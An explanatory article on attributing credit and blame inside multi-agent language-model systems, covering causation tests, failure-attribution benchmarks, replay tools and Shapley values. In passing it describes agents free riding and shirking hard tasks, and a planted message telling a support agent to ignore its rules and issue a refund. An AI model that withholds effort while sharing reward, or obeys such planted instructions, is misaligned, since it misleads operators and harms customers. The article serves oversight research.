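# Detecting free riding and unaccountable influence inside multi-agent AI systems

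## Agent teams, shared results and the operator's problem

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that work on one task and return one result. Each agent is an AI model with a role, instructions and tools. The model is nearly always a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text and computer code to generate both. Companies and researchers use these systems to write software, search the web, analyse company filings and prove theorems. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the system and is accountable for what it does.

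An operator usually sees only the result and the bill, so it is hard to tell which agent caused a mistake, whether one did almost nothing, which one set the direction for the rest, or whose conduct ran up the bill. Free riding and unaccountable influence can therefore go unnoticed. An agent free rides when it withholds effort it could have given while sharing in the reward that others' effort produces. An agent's influence is unaccountable when nobody traces it to that agent, or when its costs and blame fall on others. Many of the methods for detecting either in teams of language models date from 2025 and 2026, and they borrow heavily from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how groups produce value and how to divide it.

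### What a team consists of

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into four parts: a language model that reasons, a set of actions, a memory, and a rule that chooses the next action based on everything the agent has seen so far. The actions are tool calls, such as a web search, a file edit or a terminal command. The agent calls a tool, adds the result to its memory and chooses again. A single-agent system has one such loop. When a system has two or more, the designer must also decide which agents can send messages to which others and how to combine their outputs.

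In many systems that second job falls to an orchestrator, the agent that assigns subtasks to the others and assembles their results. *InconLens* (2026), a tool for diagnosing inconsistent behaviour in agent systems, describes an orchestrator that also monitors progress and decides whether to continue, change strategy or stop. In the systems that *SwarmBench* (2026) covers, the orchestrator starts new agents during the run and chooses each one's role description, underlying model, tools and background material, so the operator does not know beforehand how many agents there will be.

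Roles can also move between agents. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a system for long research questions, the surrounding software changes an agent's instructions, tools and access rights with each assignment, and an agent that has finished browsing the web becomes a reviewer when it is next idle. Several agents therefore act as reviewer at different times, which makes it harder to tell which one approved a bad answer.

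Agents communicate by messaging each other in ordinary language or by writing to a shared memory, such as a folder or a database. The trace is the recorded sequence of messages, actions and tool results from one run. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) treats the trace as a graph. Each event (the creation of an agent, a message, a tool call, a returned summary, a step that merges several outputs) is a point labelled with an agent, a role and some content. Links between the points show which events depend on others. For example, a tool call depends on the orchestrator's decision to authorise it.

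The trace is the operator's main evidence, but it records only what happened, however much is logged. Most questions about responsibility are counterfactual, meaning they are about what would have happened if one specified thing had been different. In Zhang's example, an orchestrator decides to create an extra agent. The trace shows what followed from that decision but not what would have followed from the opposite one, so it cannot by itself show whether the extra agent helped. To find out, the operator needs runs from the same starting point in which the orchestrator does not create the agent, or strong assumptions.

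### Four arrangements, and a team of a thousand

Kim and colleagues classify teams by which agents can communicate with each other. They compared four arrangements with a single agent across 260 configurations of models and tasks, keeping tools, prompts and computing budget equal. The last two columns of the table below show the change in average score, relative to a single agent, on a financial analysis benchmark and on a planning benchmark set in the game Minecraft.

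| Arrangement | Who exchanges messages | Coordination overhead | Finance | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Agents only report to an aggregator | 58% | +57% | −70.0% |
| Centralised | Orchestrator with each agent | 285% | +80.8% | −50.3% |
| Decentralised | Every agent with every other | 263% | +74.5% | −41.5% |
| Hybrid | Orchestrator with each agent, plus some direct links | 515% | +73.1% | −39.1% |

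The models date from 2025, so the exact figures have probably shifted, but the reason the results differed between the two tasks is more durable. Financial research divides well because agents can read different sources at the same time. Crafting a wall in Minecraft takes a single agent three steps. The centralised teams divided this work among a recipe researcher, an inventory checker and a crafter, although looking up the recipe is instantaneous and every agent can see the inventory. The inventory checker in such a team adds nothing, even though it has done exactly what the orchestrator asked.

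The arrangement of a team also affects how far mistakes spread. An orchestrator that checks work before merging it will stop some errors, while the aggregator in the independent teams only joined the outputs. From the traces, Kim and colleagues estimated that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised ones 4.4 times. These numbers measure extra work caused by coordination failures. A plainer measure, a team's failure rate divided by a single agent's, ranges only from about 1.1 to 1.3.

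Teams have since become much larger. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Barry Zhang, Tianyi Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, gave them 60 statements to prove in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. One agent led 999 helpers. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a sealed-off virtual machine, and submitted proofs to a shared code repository, where a grader checked them. The agents used a common database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work. The team was nominally centralised, but it behaved more like a hybrid because helpers could learn from one another through the database.

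The grader could establish that a proof was correct, but not how the agents had affected one another. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes an earlier run in which dozens of agents produced the first complete proof of this kind in 11 days. The timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* includes excerpts from their reasoning. On the third day, one agent pointed out that another's claim was wrong; the second agent checked, agreed and dropped its planned route. On the fourth day, an agent examined a lemma that another had labelled as a few days' work and found that it depended on a theorem the project had estimated would take months. Interventions like these can prevent a lot of wasted work without adding any lines to the finished proof.

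### One score for everybody

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler. They used nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 of computing to produce a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux operating system. These figures are totals for the team, so they don't show what each agent contributed. All 16 could have worked equally hard, or five could have done nearly everything while another spent its sessions undoing the others' changes.

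Reading the product itself more closely helps less than one might hope. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that what an agent contributes depends on where its text ends up and what later agents do with it. One agent finds a fact, another rewords it, a third puts it in the answer, and only the third one's wording survives. Nor do individual test scores settle the matter, because a team can do things that none of its members can. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, let agents without assigned roles share a directory while they worked on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems. A team solved as many tasks as four times that number of agents working separately, and teams reliably solved a task that no single agent could. Everyone's solo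 score on that task is zero, which is no guide to how the success came about. (With little computing power, or no clear measure of progress, separate agents sometimes did better.)

Agents can also behave badly in a way that shows up only as slow progress. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, found that agents without defined roles chose small, safe changes and avoided conflict with one another, and none took on the big, complex tasks. Its engineers then created separate roles for a planner, an executor solely responsible for delivering the plan, workers and a judge. Their stated aim was to give agents ownership and accountability.

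The term "reward" comes from the study of people. For an AI agent, it can mean either a training signal or selection by an operator. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's behaviour and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. If they score only the team, every agent gets the same score. In the paper on orchestration traces, Chenchen Zhang argues informally, without a proof, that when such a reward is spread evenly over a long trace, the part that reflects any one decision becomes hard to tell from noise. An operator who keeps or copies the agents in successful teams and replaces the others also favours certain behaviour, whether or not the agents want to be kept. In both cases, an agent that skips work can get the same reward as one that does it, which makes free riding possible.

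An agent's effort is the computation it puts to use on a task, including tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) used for reasoning, tool calls, and tests it runs before handing over its work. Cost includes the same resources, as seen by whoever supplies them, along with time and risk. Effort and cost can differ. An agent that rewrites a working program four times incurs a large cost and adds nothing, and one that runs an untested command on a company's files may use very few tokens while exposing someone else to a serious loss.

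### A planner, a coder and a reviewer

These distinctions are easier to see in a small invented team. The planner P reads a request for a program and writes a plan. The coder C writes the program. The reviewer R reads the program and sends back corrections. Real systems are similar. *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026) tests a pipeline of planner, solver, critic and judge in which each agent after the planner sees only the output of the one before it. P, C and R work under the same restriction.

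The score is the percentage of tasks on which the final program passes its tests. A coalition is any subset of the agents.

| Coalition | Score |
|---|---|
| No agents | 0 |
| P alone | 0 |
| C alone | 40 |
| R alone | 0 |
| P and C | 70 |
| P and R | 0 |
| C and R | 60 |
| P, C and R | 80 |

Plans and reviews earn no points without a program, so every row without C is zero. The solo scores add up to 40 and the full team scores 80, so half of the team's score appears only when agents work together.

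An operator could fill in such a table by switching agents off. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agents That Matter* with teams of four or five agents, plus an orchestrator in some arrangements. They ran each configuration three times on 100 tasks and averaged the results. P, C and R can form seven coalitions with at least one member, so the same procedure would take 2,100 runs.

Before the first run, the operator has to decide what happens when an agent is missing. Here, if P is absent, the request goes straight to C; if R is absent, C's first draft is final; and if C is absent, there is no program and the score is zero. The remaining agents must then do the task again, since C will write different code without a plan and R will have different code to review. Using the same tasks for every coalition also helps. With 100 tasks, one run each, a team whose true success rate is 70%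 will typically score from 61 to 79, so two coalitions tested on different tasks could easily be ranked in the wrong order by chance. This section treats the figures in the table as exact.

The procedure does not scale because each additional agent doubles the number of coalitions. Ten agents can form 1,023 coalitions with at least one member, and for a team of 1,000 the count has 302 digits. Lu and colleagues kept their teams small for this reason. They allow the score to be success or any other number computed from a trace, including token use, so an operator who cares about cost could record a second table from the same runs.

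### Four questions about one failure

Suppose the full team gets a request to remove duplicate customers from a database, where "duplicate" means the same email address. P's plan mistakenly tells C to match customers by surname, and C writes the program that way. R asks for neater error handling, then for different variable names, then for a new file layout, and C rewrites the program each time. R approves the fourth version, which deletes all but one customer with each surname. P has used 2,000 tokens, R 18,000 and C 90,000, including 60,000 on the rewrites.

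If the operator corrects the one line about surnames, reruns the task from that point, and the program passes, then P's plan caused the failure. Neither C nor R had seen the request, and R's comments made no difference to the failure.

The table, unlike this single trace, helps show how much each agent contributes to the team's work in general. C belongs to every coalition that scores above zero and is the only agent that scores anything alone, so any sensible ranking would put it first, but calculating each agent's share from the eight scores requires a further method. P is useful despite its blunder, because across the whole set of tasks the coder does better with a plan than without one. Jiang and colleagues found the opposite mismatch in their experiments, where some agents that supplied little of the content could still do a lot of damage when the researchers disturbed their work.

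Agents can also be ranked by how much they steered the others. P determined what C built, and R made C rebuild it three times. C contributed the most but ranks last on steering because it gave no instructions to anyone. Steering needs its own question because R's comments changed most of what C did that day but had no effect on whether the program worked.

The last question is who bore the burden. C used the most tokens and P the fewest, although P ranks first as the cause of the failure. C's total includes 60,000 tokens that resulted from R's requests, and token counts omit the harm to customers whose records have disappeared. An operator who simply removed the agent with the highest token bill would remove C and be left with P and R, which together score zero.

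## Which agent caused a failure

In the duplicate-customer example, the operator could correct one line of P's plan, rerun the task and see the program pass. This is the but-for test used in courts, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. Halpern (2015) says in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* that most recent definitions of causation start from the same idea. The test gives a clear answer in the example because the run contained only one original error that mattered, but many failed runs contain several.

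### Where the but-for test breaks

Suppose P again tells C to match customers by surname, and C makes an unrelated mistake that causes its program to crash halfway through. If the operator corrects only the plan, the program still crashes, and if the operator fixes only the crash, the program deletes the wrong customers. The run fails either way, so by the but-for test neither agent caused the failure.

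In another version of the story, R can see the original request and has the job of checking the program against it. P makes the surname mistake and R overlooks it. Correcting either agent's step would rescue the run, so both are but-for causes. That is reasonable, but the test can't divide the failure between them. An operator who attributed the whole loss to each but-for cause would count it twice. *Causes and Explanations* (2013) illustrates the same two situations with two matches in a forest. In one case either match is enough to burn the forest down, and in the other the fire dies unless both are lit.

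The but-for test can also fail because of timing. In an example that Halpern borrows from the philosophers Paul and Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle anyway, so her throw fails the test even though her rock did the damage. The same thing can easily happen with software agents, for instance when two of them send commands to delete the same table a second apart.

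### Actual causes and degrees of responsibility

In 2001 the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual cause, meaning the cause of one particular event rather than a general law such as "smoking causes lung cancer". They describe a situation with variables, such as whether Suzy throws, and equations that determine each variable from the others. They then apply the but-for test with some of the other variables set by hand. With Billy set not to throw, the bottle breaks if Suzy throws and survives if she doesn't, so her throw counts as a cause.

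The same move would wrongly make Billy's throw a cause, so the definition has to restrict the contingencies. Halpern's 2015 version has the simplest restriction. We may freeze other variables at their actual values, but may not give them new ones. The model also needs a variable for whether each rock hits. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we freeze that fact and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. If we take away Billy's throw instead, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle whichever variables we freeze, so Billy's throw is not a cause.

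X is a cause of an outcome if (1) X and the outcome both happened, (2) changing X would have prevented the outcome with some set of other variables (possibly none) held at their actual values, and (3) X contains nothing unnecessary. The third condition rules out "lighting a match and sneezing" as the cause of a fire. Neither P's surname error nor C's crash meets the second condition alone, but changing both would have prevented the failure, so the pair is the cause and each error is part of it.

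*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2018) replaces the all-or-nothing judgment of whether X caused an outcome with a degree of responsibility between 0 and 1. If X is a cause, its degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on X. If X is not a cause, its degree is 0. The paper's main example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets all eleven votes, five other people must switch before the outcome depends on a given vote, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6–5, the outcome already depends on each vote for the winner, so each of those six voters has degree 1.

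The same arithmetic applies to a panel of three AI reviewers who all approve a faulty program. If a single rejection would have blocked it, each reviewer has degree 1. If blocking takes a majority, each has degree 1/2, because one other reviewer must switch to rejecting before their own vote can change the outcome. Degrees can also differ when voters have unequal power. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives an example in which one voter controls eight votes, another controls three, and both back the winner. The larger voter has degree 1. The smaller has degree 1/2, because their votes could change the outcome only if the larger voter split the eight votes evenly.

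For P's surname error and C's crash, k is 1, so each has degree 1/2. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) uses Halpern's later definition and divides 1 by the number of events in the joint cause, which gives the same figure for a forest fire with two sufficient causes. When P errs and R overlooks it, each has degree 1. These degrees measure how close an agent came to deciding the outcome alone. They don't add up to a fixed total, so an operator can't use them to split a bill. The eleven voters' degrees sum to 11/6, and the six voters' degrees sum to 6. The Shapley value, which averages an agent's contribution over every order of assembling the team, does add up to a fixed total. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) cites evidence that degrees of responsibility qualitatively match how people allocate responsibility.

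Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which depends on what the agent knew before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has degree of blame 1/10, the responsibility he should have expected to bear. In the original database run, the task would have succeeded if C's program had matched by email address, so that program has degree of responsibility 1, as does P's plan. But C had never seen the request and had no reason to doubt the plan, so C's degree of blame is close to zero. Chockler and Halpern add that a court may care more about what someone should have known than about what they knew. They deliberately leave intentions out of their definitions.

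The numbers depend on how someone models the situation. Suzy has degree 1/2 in a model that records only who threw, and can have degree 1 in a model that also records whose rock hit. Halpern says he knows no convincing way to argue that one definition of cause is right, and aims only to show that his is useful. Language models add another problem, because nobody has equations for what an agent would have written if it had received a different message. The only way to find out is to run the agent again, and it may write something different each time. Researchers have therefore used simpler definitions that they can apply to a trace.

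### The earliest error or the last chance

The most widely used of these comes from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). A mistake in a failed run is a decisive error if the run would have succeeded with a correct action at that step, keeping all earlier steps the same and letting later ones change in response. If several mistakes qualify, the failure is attributed to the earliest. In symbols, if D is the set of pairs (i, t) such that correcting agent i's mistake at step t turns failure into success, the failure is attributed to the pair in D with the smallest t.

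Zhang and colleagues say that after a step is corrected, the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness", while *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reruns the system from the corrected step. For most failures this makes no difference, but it does when P's surname error and C's crash occur together. If the later actions all become correct, C's crash disappears and P is the culprit. If C writes the program again, the new program may crash too, and then the run has no decisive error.

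*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes the agents' duties into account. If one agent invents a fact and another agent, whose job is to check facts, misses it two steps later, the paper attributes the failure to the checker, because the run was recoverable until then. So if R can see the request and has to check the program against it, the culprit is R under this convention and P under the earliest-error rule.

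In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) attributes a failure to the last step at which deciding again could still have prevented it, which he calls the point of commitment. In his example, a customer-support agent receives a message containing a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The tool call moves the money, but Shah attributes the failure to the decision one step before, because the call follows mechanically from it.

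An annotator looking for the earliest decisive error could choose the order look-up, because no refund would have followed if the agent had reported the message as an attack instead. This choice depends on counting it as a mistake to carry on without comment. With two agents, the disagreement is also about which agent is at fault. If a triage agent reads incoming mail and forwards this message with the planted instruction intact, the triage agent is at fault under the earliest-error rule, but the support agent is at fault if blame is assigned at the point of commitment.

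For repair, I-would-fix-it-here questions have different answers depending on the fault.

A check on the support agent's decision would also stop bad refunds that began with a different message or another agent's mistake, which is a reason to put the check at the later step. Checking the origin is more useful when the steps in between use a lot of compute. In the database run, catching the surname line in the plan would have saved most of C's 90,000 tokens.

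Neither rule assigns blame well. The agent that made the earliest error may have had its work checked by another agent whose job was to catch such mistakes, and the agent with the last chance to prevent the failure may have acted sensibly on what it had been told. Blame depends on what each agent could see and what its job was, so Chen and colleagues' convention comes closest to assigning it correctly, provided that the operator wrote down each agent's duties before the failure.

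### How replay works

Shah's software finds the point of commitment by experiment. For each step, it restores the instructions, tool descriptions and full message history exactly as they were when the agent acted, and keeps every earlier action unchanged. It then has the same model make that decision again from the same input and lets the run continue to the end. Because the model's output is partly random, the software repeats this many times and scores each ending. It compares how often the new runs end badly with what happened in the original run, and puts a confidence interval around the difference.

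Redrawing an early decision also redraws all the later ones, because the agent now has a new history to respond to. For example, if only step 2 matters in a failed three-step run, and the agent gets that step wrong half the time, redrawing step 2 makes half the new runs succeed. Redrawing step 1 has the same effect, because it also redraws step 2. Redrawing step 3 makes none succeed, because the bad decision at step 2 stays in place. Steps 1 and 2 have effects of the same size, so size can't show which one caused the failure. Shah's rule is to choose the latest step whose confidence interval excludes zero, which here is step 2.

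That rule makes the answer depend on the computing budget. If 10 of 20 new runs end badly, the 95% interval for the true failure rate is about 30% to 70%. If deciding again at a late step would rescue one run in fifty, 20 runs will usually show no effect, but several thousand runs will show it. A larger budget can therefore move the point of commitment to a later step, and possibly to a different agent.

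Redrawing detects decisions that could easily have gone the other way, but it misses an agent's consistent faults. If P writes "surname" every time it sees this kind of request, redrawing its plan will never make the run succeed, so the measured effect will be zero even though correcting the plan would fix the failure. An operator who suspects a consistent fault needs one of the other interventions in Shah's software, which can force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or swap in another model.

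Shah tested the method on small artificial models built so that he knew the correct answers. In a three-step model with one pivotal step, the method found that step. In another model, the run failed only if two particular steps both went wrong. His estimate of the Shapley value gave those two steps 0.44 and 0.45, and gave a step that played no part in the failure about 0. The values summed to 0.909, against a correct total of 0.91. The single-step effects added up to more than the total, the same double counting that the but-for test leads to. These results show that the calculation works when the causal structure is known and simple, but not how well it works on a long run with real agents.

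In real runs, commercial model providers don't return identical output for identical input, even at settings meant to remove randomness, so the software reports how often a replayed action matches the original. Shah's demonstrations use mock tools because rerunning a real support agent twenty times could issue twenty refunds.

### How well models read logs

Giving the trace to a language model and asking it who was at fault takes far less work. To measure how well this works, Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs in which human experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. The tasks are questions that usually require web research. Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, produced 58 of the runs, and teams that a program assembled for each task produced the other 126. The Magentic-One runs are much longer, averaging about 50 steps against 9.

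Three methods were tested with GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI: showing it the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time, and repeatedly halving the log. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for naming the step was right 14.2% of the time. These figures average over both kinds of system and over prompts with and without the task's correct answer. A random guess at the step, averaged the same way, is right 11.6% of the time, so GPT-4o was barely better than chance at finding the step. A random guess at the agent is right about 21% of the time, so GPT-4o was much better than chance at finding the agent.

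Accuracy has improved a lot since. The table gives percentages for the two parts of the benchmark.

| Method and underlying model | Hand-crafted: agent | Hand-crafted: step | Generated: agent | Generated: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| One step at a time, GPT-4o | 32.8 | 8.8 | 26.0 | 15.3 |
| EMFA, GPT-4o | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| EMFA, Qwen3.5-397B | 72.4 | 29.3 | 56.3 | 39.7 |
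| EMFA, GLM-4.7 | 67.2 | 25.9 | 53.6 | 40.5 |
| EMFA, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.4 | 24.6 | 55.6 | 40.5 |
| One step at a time, GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.1 | 25.0 | 61.9 | 50.8 |
| One step at a time, GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.9 | 35.7 | 65.1 | 52.4 |
| One step at a time, Sonnet 5 | 67.9 | 28.6 | 57.1 | 42.9 |
| One step at a time, Opus 4.8 | 78.6 | 39.3 | 61.9 | 46.0 |
| One step at a time, Opus 5 | 82.1 | 35.7 | 66.7 | 50.8 |

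*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called EMFA. It starts at the step where the failure became visible and works backwards through the steps whose information fed into it. A language model then goes forwards through those steps and marks where an error entered, spread or was corrected. EMFA also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This produces at most four candidate causes, and the model judges whether repairing each one would have prevented the failure. Liao and colleagues call this last stage counterfactual verification, but it relies on the model's opinion and doesn't rerun the system.

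The last five rows come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested newer models with a simple prompt. These models did about as well as EMFA did with GPT-4o, which suggests that better models achieve by themselves much of what EMFA's elaborate method added. The samples are too small to rank the results more finely. The study's percentages correspond to about 28 hand-crafted and 63 generated runs, half the benchmark, and with 28 runs a score of 39% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 24% to 58%. Even on the full set, EMFA beat the previous best method at finding the step on hand-crafted systems by only 3.45 percentage points, or two runs out of 58.

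Some of the gains may also have little to do with understanding the failure. In *Scope Delineation Before Localization*, Sun, Li and colleagues first draw up a shortlist of suspicious steps, then show it to the model when asking it to choose. On the generated runs, shortlists based on rules about typical faults gave 33.3% step accuracy, compared with 31.8% for shortlists picked at random. The rules made a larger difference on the longer hand-crafted runs, where accuracy was 27.8% with them and 14.8% with random shortlists.

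Models' internal activations also seem to contain more information about the faulty step than their answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of Qwen 7B, a small open model, and it found the step in 47.6% of the generated runs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt they tried on the same model. Jin and colleagues' ReCast, which also uses internal activations, reached 45.4% on the generated runs and 33.3% on the hand-crafted ones. Both methods are trained on runs with labelled culprits, so they may be learning the labellers' habits as well as the signs of a real cause.

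Newer benchmarks give a mixed picture. Chen and colleagues' TraceElephant has 220 failed runs and includes what each agent received as well as what it wrote. Who&When mostly lacks those inputs, and Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of its cases nobody could reliably identify the culprit from the outputs alone. With the full trace, their best log-reading method found the agent in 65.9% of runs and the step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, these fell to 54% and 17%. An operator who wants to know who caused a failure should therefore record what every agent was shown. (All such figures assume that nobody has altered the log.)

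On Who&When Pro, a larger successor, Jin and colleagues report 91.4% step accuracy for ReCast and 63.6% for GPT-5.6 Luna reading one step at a time. But a random guess on the same benchmark is right 25.7% of the time, so many of its runs must have only a few steps to choose from. ReCast was also trained on other runs from that benchmark. On the Magentic-One runs in TraceElephant, where a random guess is right 5.9% of the time, ReCast found the right step 27.0% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 15.9%.

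### Testing a diagnosis

A diagnosis based on reading the logs is a hypothesis, which an operator can test if they can restart the system from a saved state. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates this test. Its software splits a failed run into trials, each consisting of a plan and the attempt to carry it out. For each trial, a language model suggests which step was faulty and edits the orchestrator's plan or its instructions to another agent. The system then runs three times from the edited point. The diagnosis counts as validated if at least two runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents follow the edit but get no closer to the answer.

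Ma and colleagues tested 171 diagnoses on Who&When tasks. They validated 27, partially validated 8 and refuted 31, so when a test gave a clear answer, the model's plausible account of the failure was wrong about as often as it was right. The other 105 were inconclusive, usually because the agents did not or could not carry out the edit. On a set of easier tasks, the researchers validated 22 of 63 diagnoses, partially validated 8 and refuted 15, and the other 18 were inconclusive.

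In one refuted diagnosis, a web-browsing agent was blamed for failing to find a data file it had already opened, and telling it to open the file again changed nothing. In an inconclusive case, the edit told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but it had no tool for doing so and scrolled down only one page. Ma and colleagues then added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDF files, after which the software could rescue three runs whose tests had been inconclusive.

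A test like this still has the weaknesses of the but-for test. When either of two errors is enough to make a run fail, repairing only one doesn't prevent the failure, so the test can reject a correct diagnosis. Counting partial progress helps only if the repair visibly advances the run. A successful rerun can also be misleading, because restarting from an early step gives every later step another chance to go right. Success supports the diagnosis only if edited runs succeed more often than unedited runs restarted from the same point.

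Chen and colleagues also tried rerunning the system to check suspected causes. This raised step accuracy on TraceElephant from 30.3% to 33.3% and agent accuracy from 65.9% to 66.7%. These gains are small for the extra computing, but the score measures agreement with human labels, so a rerun that showed a label to be wrong would not raise it.

### One culprit per run

Many of the labels are uncertain. Zhang and colleagues' three experts spent 84 hours labelling the 184 runs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers, which they then settled by discussion. Ma and colleagues re-examined 29 of the runs and judged the label uncertain in 14, some for more than one reason. In nine, the system had tried several strategies, each with its own error. In five, two agents shared the fault. In one of these, the orchestrator told the browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist, and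 the browsing agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. In seven of the 14, Ma and colleagues could find no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5's answers matched the labels in 53% of the certain cases and 7% of the uncertain ones. A low score on this benchmark is therefore due partly to the model's mistakes and partly to questions that have no single answer.

Even a perfect label would leave out a lot. If P's plan and C's program were each enough to cause the failure, naming only P leaves C's fault in place for the next run. If P erred and R failed to catch it, naming either one hides that both safeguards failed. No agent was responsible for the missing scrolling tool, which the system's builders had left out, but the benchmark's format still requires an agent's name. The benchmark also excludes runs that succeeded despite a serious mistake, so an agent that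 often makes mistakes but usually doesn't cause a failure looks better than it is.

Totals over many runs are more dependable than single verdicts. Zhang and colleagues counted how often each agent was blamed across all the hand-crafted runs. Each of their three methods blamed the same agent most often as the experts did, even though the methods got most individual steps wrong. An operator can use such a count to decide which agent to improve first. The count is less useful for finding a free rider, because an agent that does almost nothing takes few steps that anyone could label the decisive error.

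## Dividing credit: leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf values

To find an agent that does almost nothing, an operator has to measure what each agent adds. The operator can do this using the scores for every combination of P, C and R. Cooperative game theory has several methods for reducing those scores to one number per agent, and the methods give different answers.

A cooperative game is a set N of n players and a function v that gives each coalition S a worth v(S), with the empty coalition worth zero. In the running example, the worth is the team's score: 40 for C alone, 70 for P and C, 60 for C and R, 80 for the full team, and zero for any coalition without C. Agent i's marginal contribution to a coalition S is the change in worth when i joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). P's marginal contribution is 30 if it joins C, 20 if it joins C and R, and zero if it joins R or starts alone.

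If agents interact, they cannot each be given a single number such that every coalition's worth is the sum of its members' numbers. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) prove this in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*. P scores 0 alone and C scores 40 alone, so those would have to be their numbers, but together they score 70. Any single figure for P therefore summarizes several marginal contributions, and the methods below differ in how much weight they give each one.

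### Removing one agent at a time

Leave-one-out (LOO) uses only an agent's marginal contribution to the full team. The operator removes one agent and sees how far the score falls. Without P the score drops from 80 to 60, so P's LOO value is 20. C's is 80, because the team scores 0 without it, and R's is 10. The three values add up to 110, although the team scored only 80.

The excess comes from complementarity, because P and C achieve more together than the sum of their separate results. The team's 80 points consist of 40 that C earns alone, 30 from C working with P's plan, 20 from C working with R's corrections, and −10 for overlap, since a coder with a good plan leaves the reviewer less to correct. Removing either P or C loses the 30 points that need both, so LOO counts them twice. It also counts the 20 points twice and the overlap three times, which gives 40 + 60 + 40 − 30 = 110.

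*The Shapley Value*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives the extreme case of a group of n members that is worth 1 when complete and nothing if anyone is missing. Each member's marginal contribution is then 1, so paying everyone that amount would take n times what the group earned.

### Averaging over every order

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a way to divide the total exactly. Suppose the team assembles one agent at a time, and each agent gets credit for the change in score when it joins. That credit depends on which agents are already there, so an agent's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order.

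| Order of joining | P adds | C adds | R adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, C, R | 0 | 70 | 10 |
| P, R, C | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| C, P, R | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| C, R, P | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| R, P, C | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| R, C, P | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| Average | 11.67 | 61.67 | 6.67 |

Each row takes the team from 0 to 80, so each row adds up to 80 and so do the averages, apart from rounding. As a formula, agent i's Shapley value is

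φ(i) = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every coalition S that excludes agent i, and s is the number of agents in S. The fraction is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. When P joins C, for example, s is 1 and n is 3, so the fraction is 1/6, because only one of the six possible orders (C, then P, then R) has only C ahead of P.

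Jiang and colleagues use a shortcut to calculate credit from a single run. It divides each joint part of the score equally among the agents that the part requires. P gets half of the 30 points it earns with C and a third of the −10 for overlap, or 15 − 3.33 = 11.67. C gets 40 + 15 + 10 − 3.33 = 61.67, and R gets 10 − 3.33 = 6.67.

### Four axioms

Shapley proved that only one way of dividing credit satisfies a short list of requirements. The usual list has four, which Wang and Jia (*Data Banzhaf*, 2022) call efficiency, symmetry, dummy player and linearity (also known as additivity).

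Efficiency means that the credits add up to the full team's score, so an operator can use them to divide a fixed bonus or computing budget with nothing left over.

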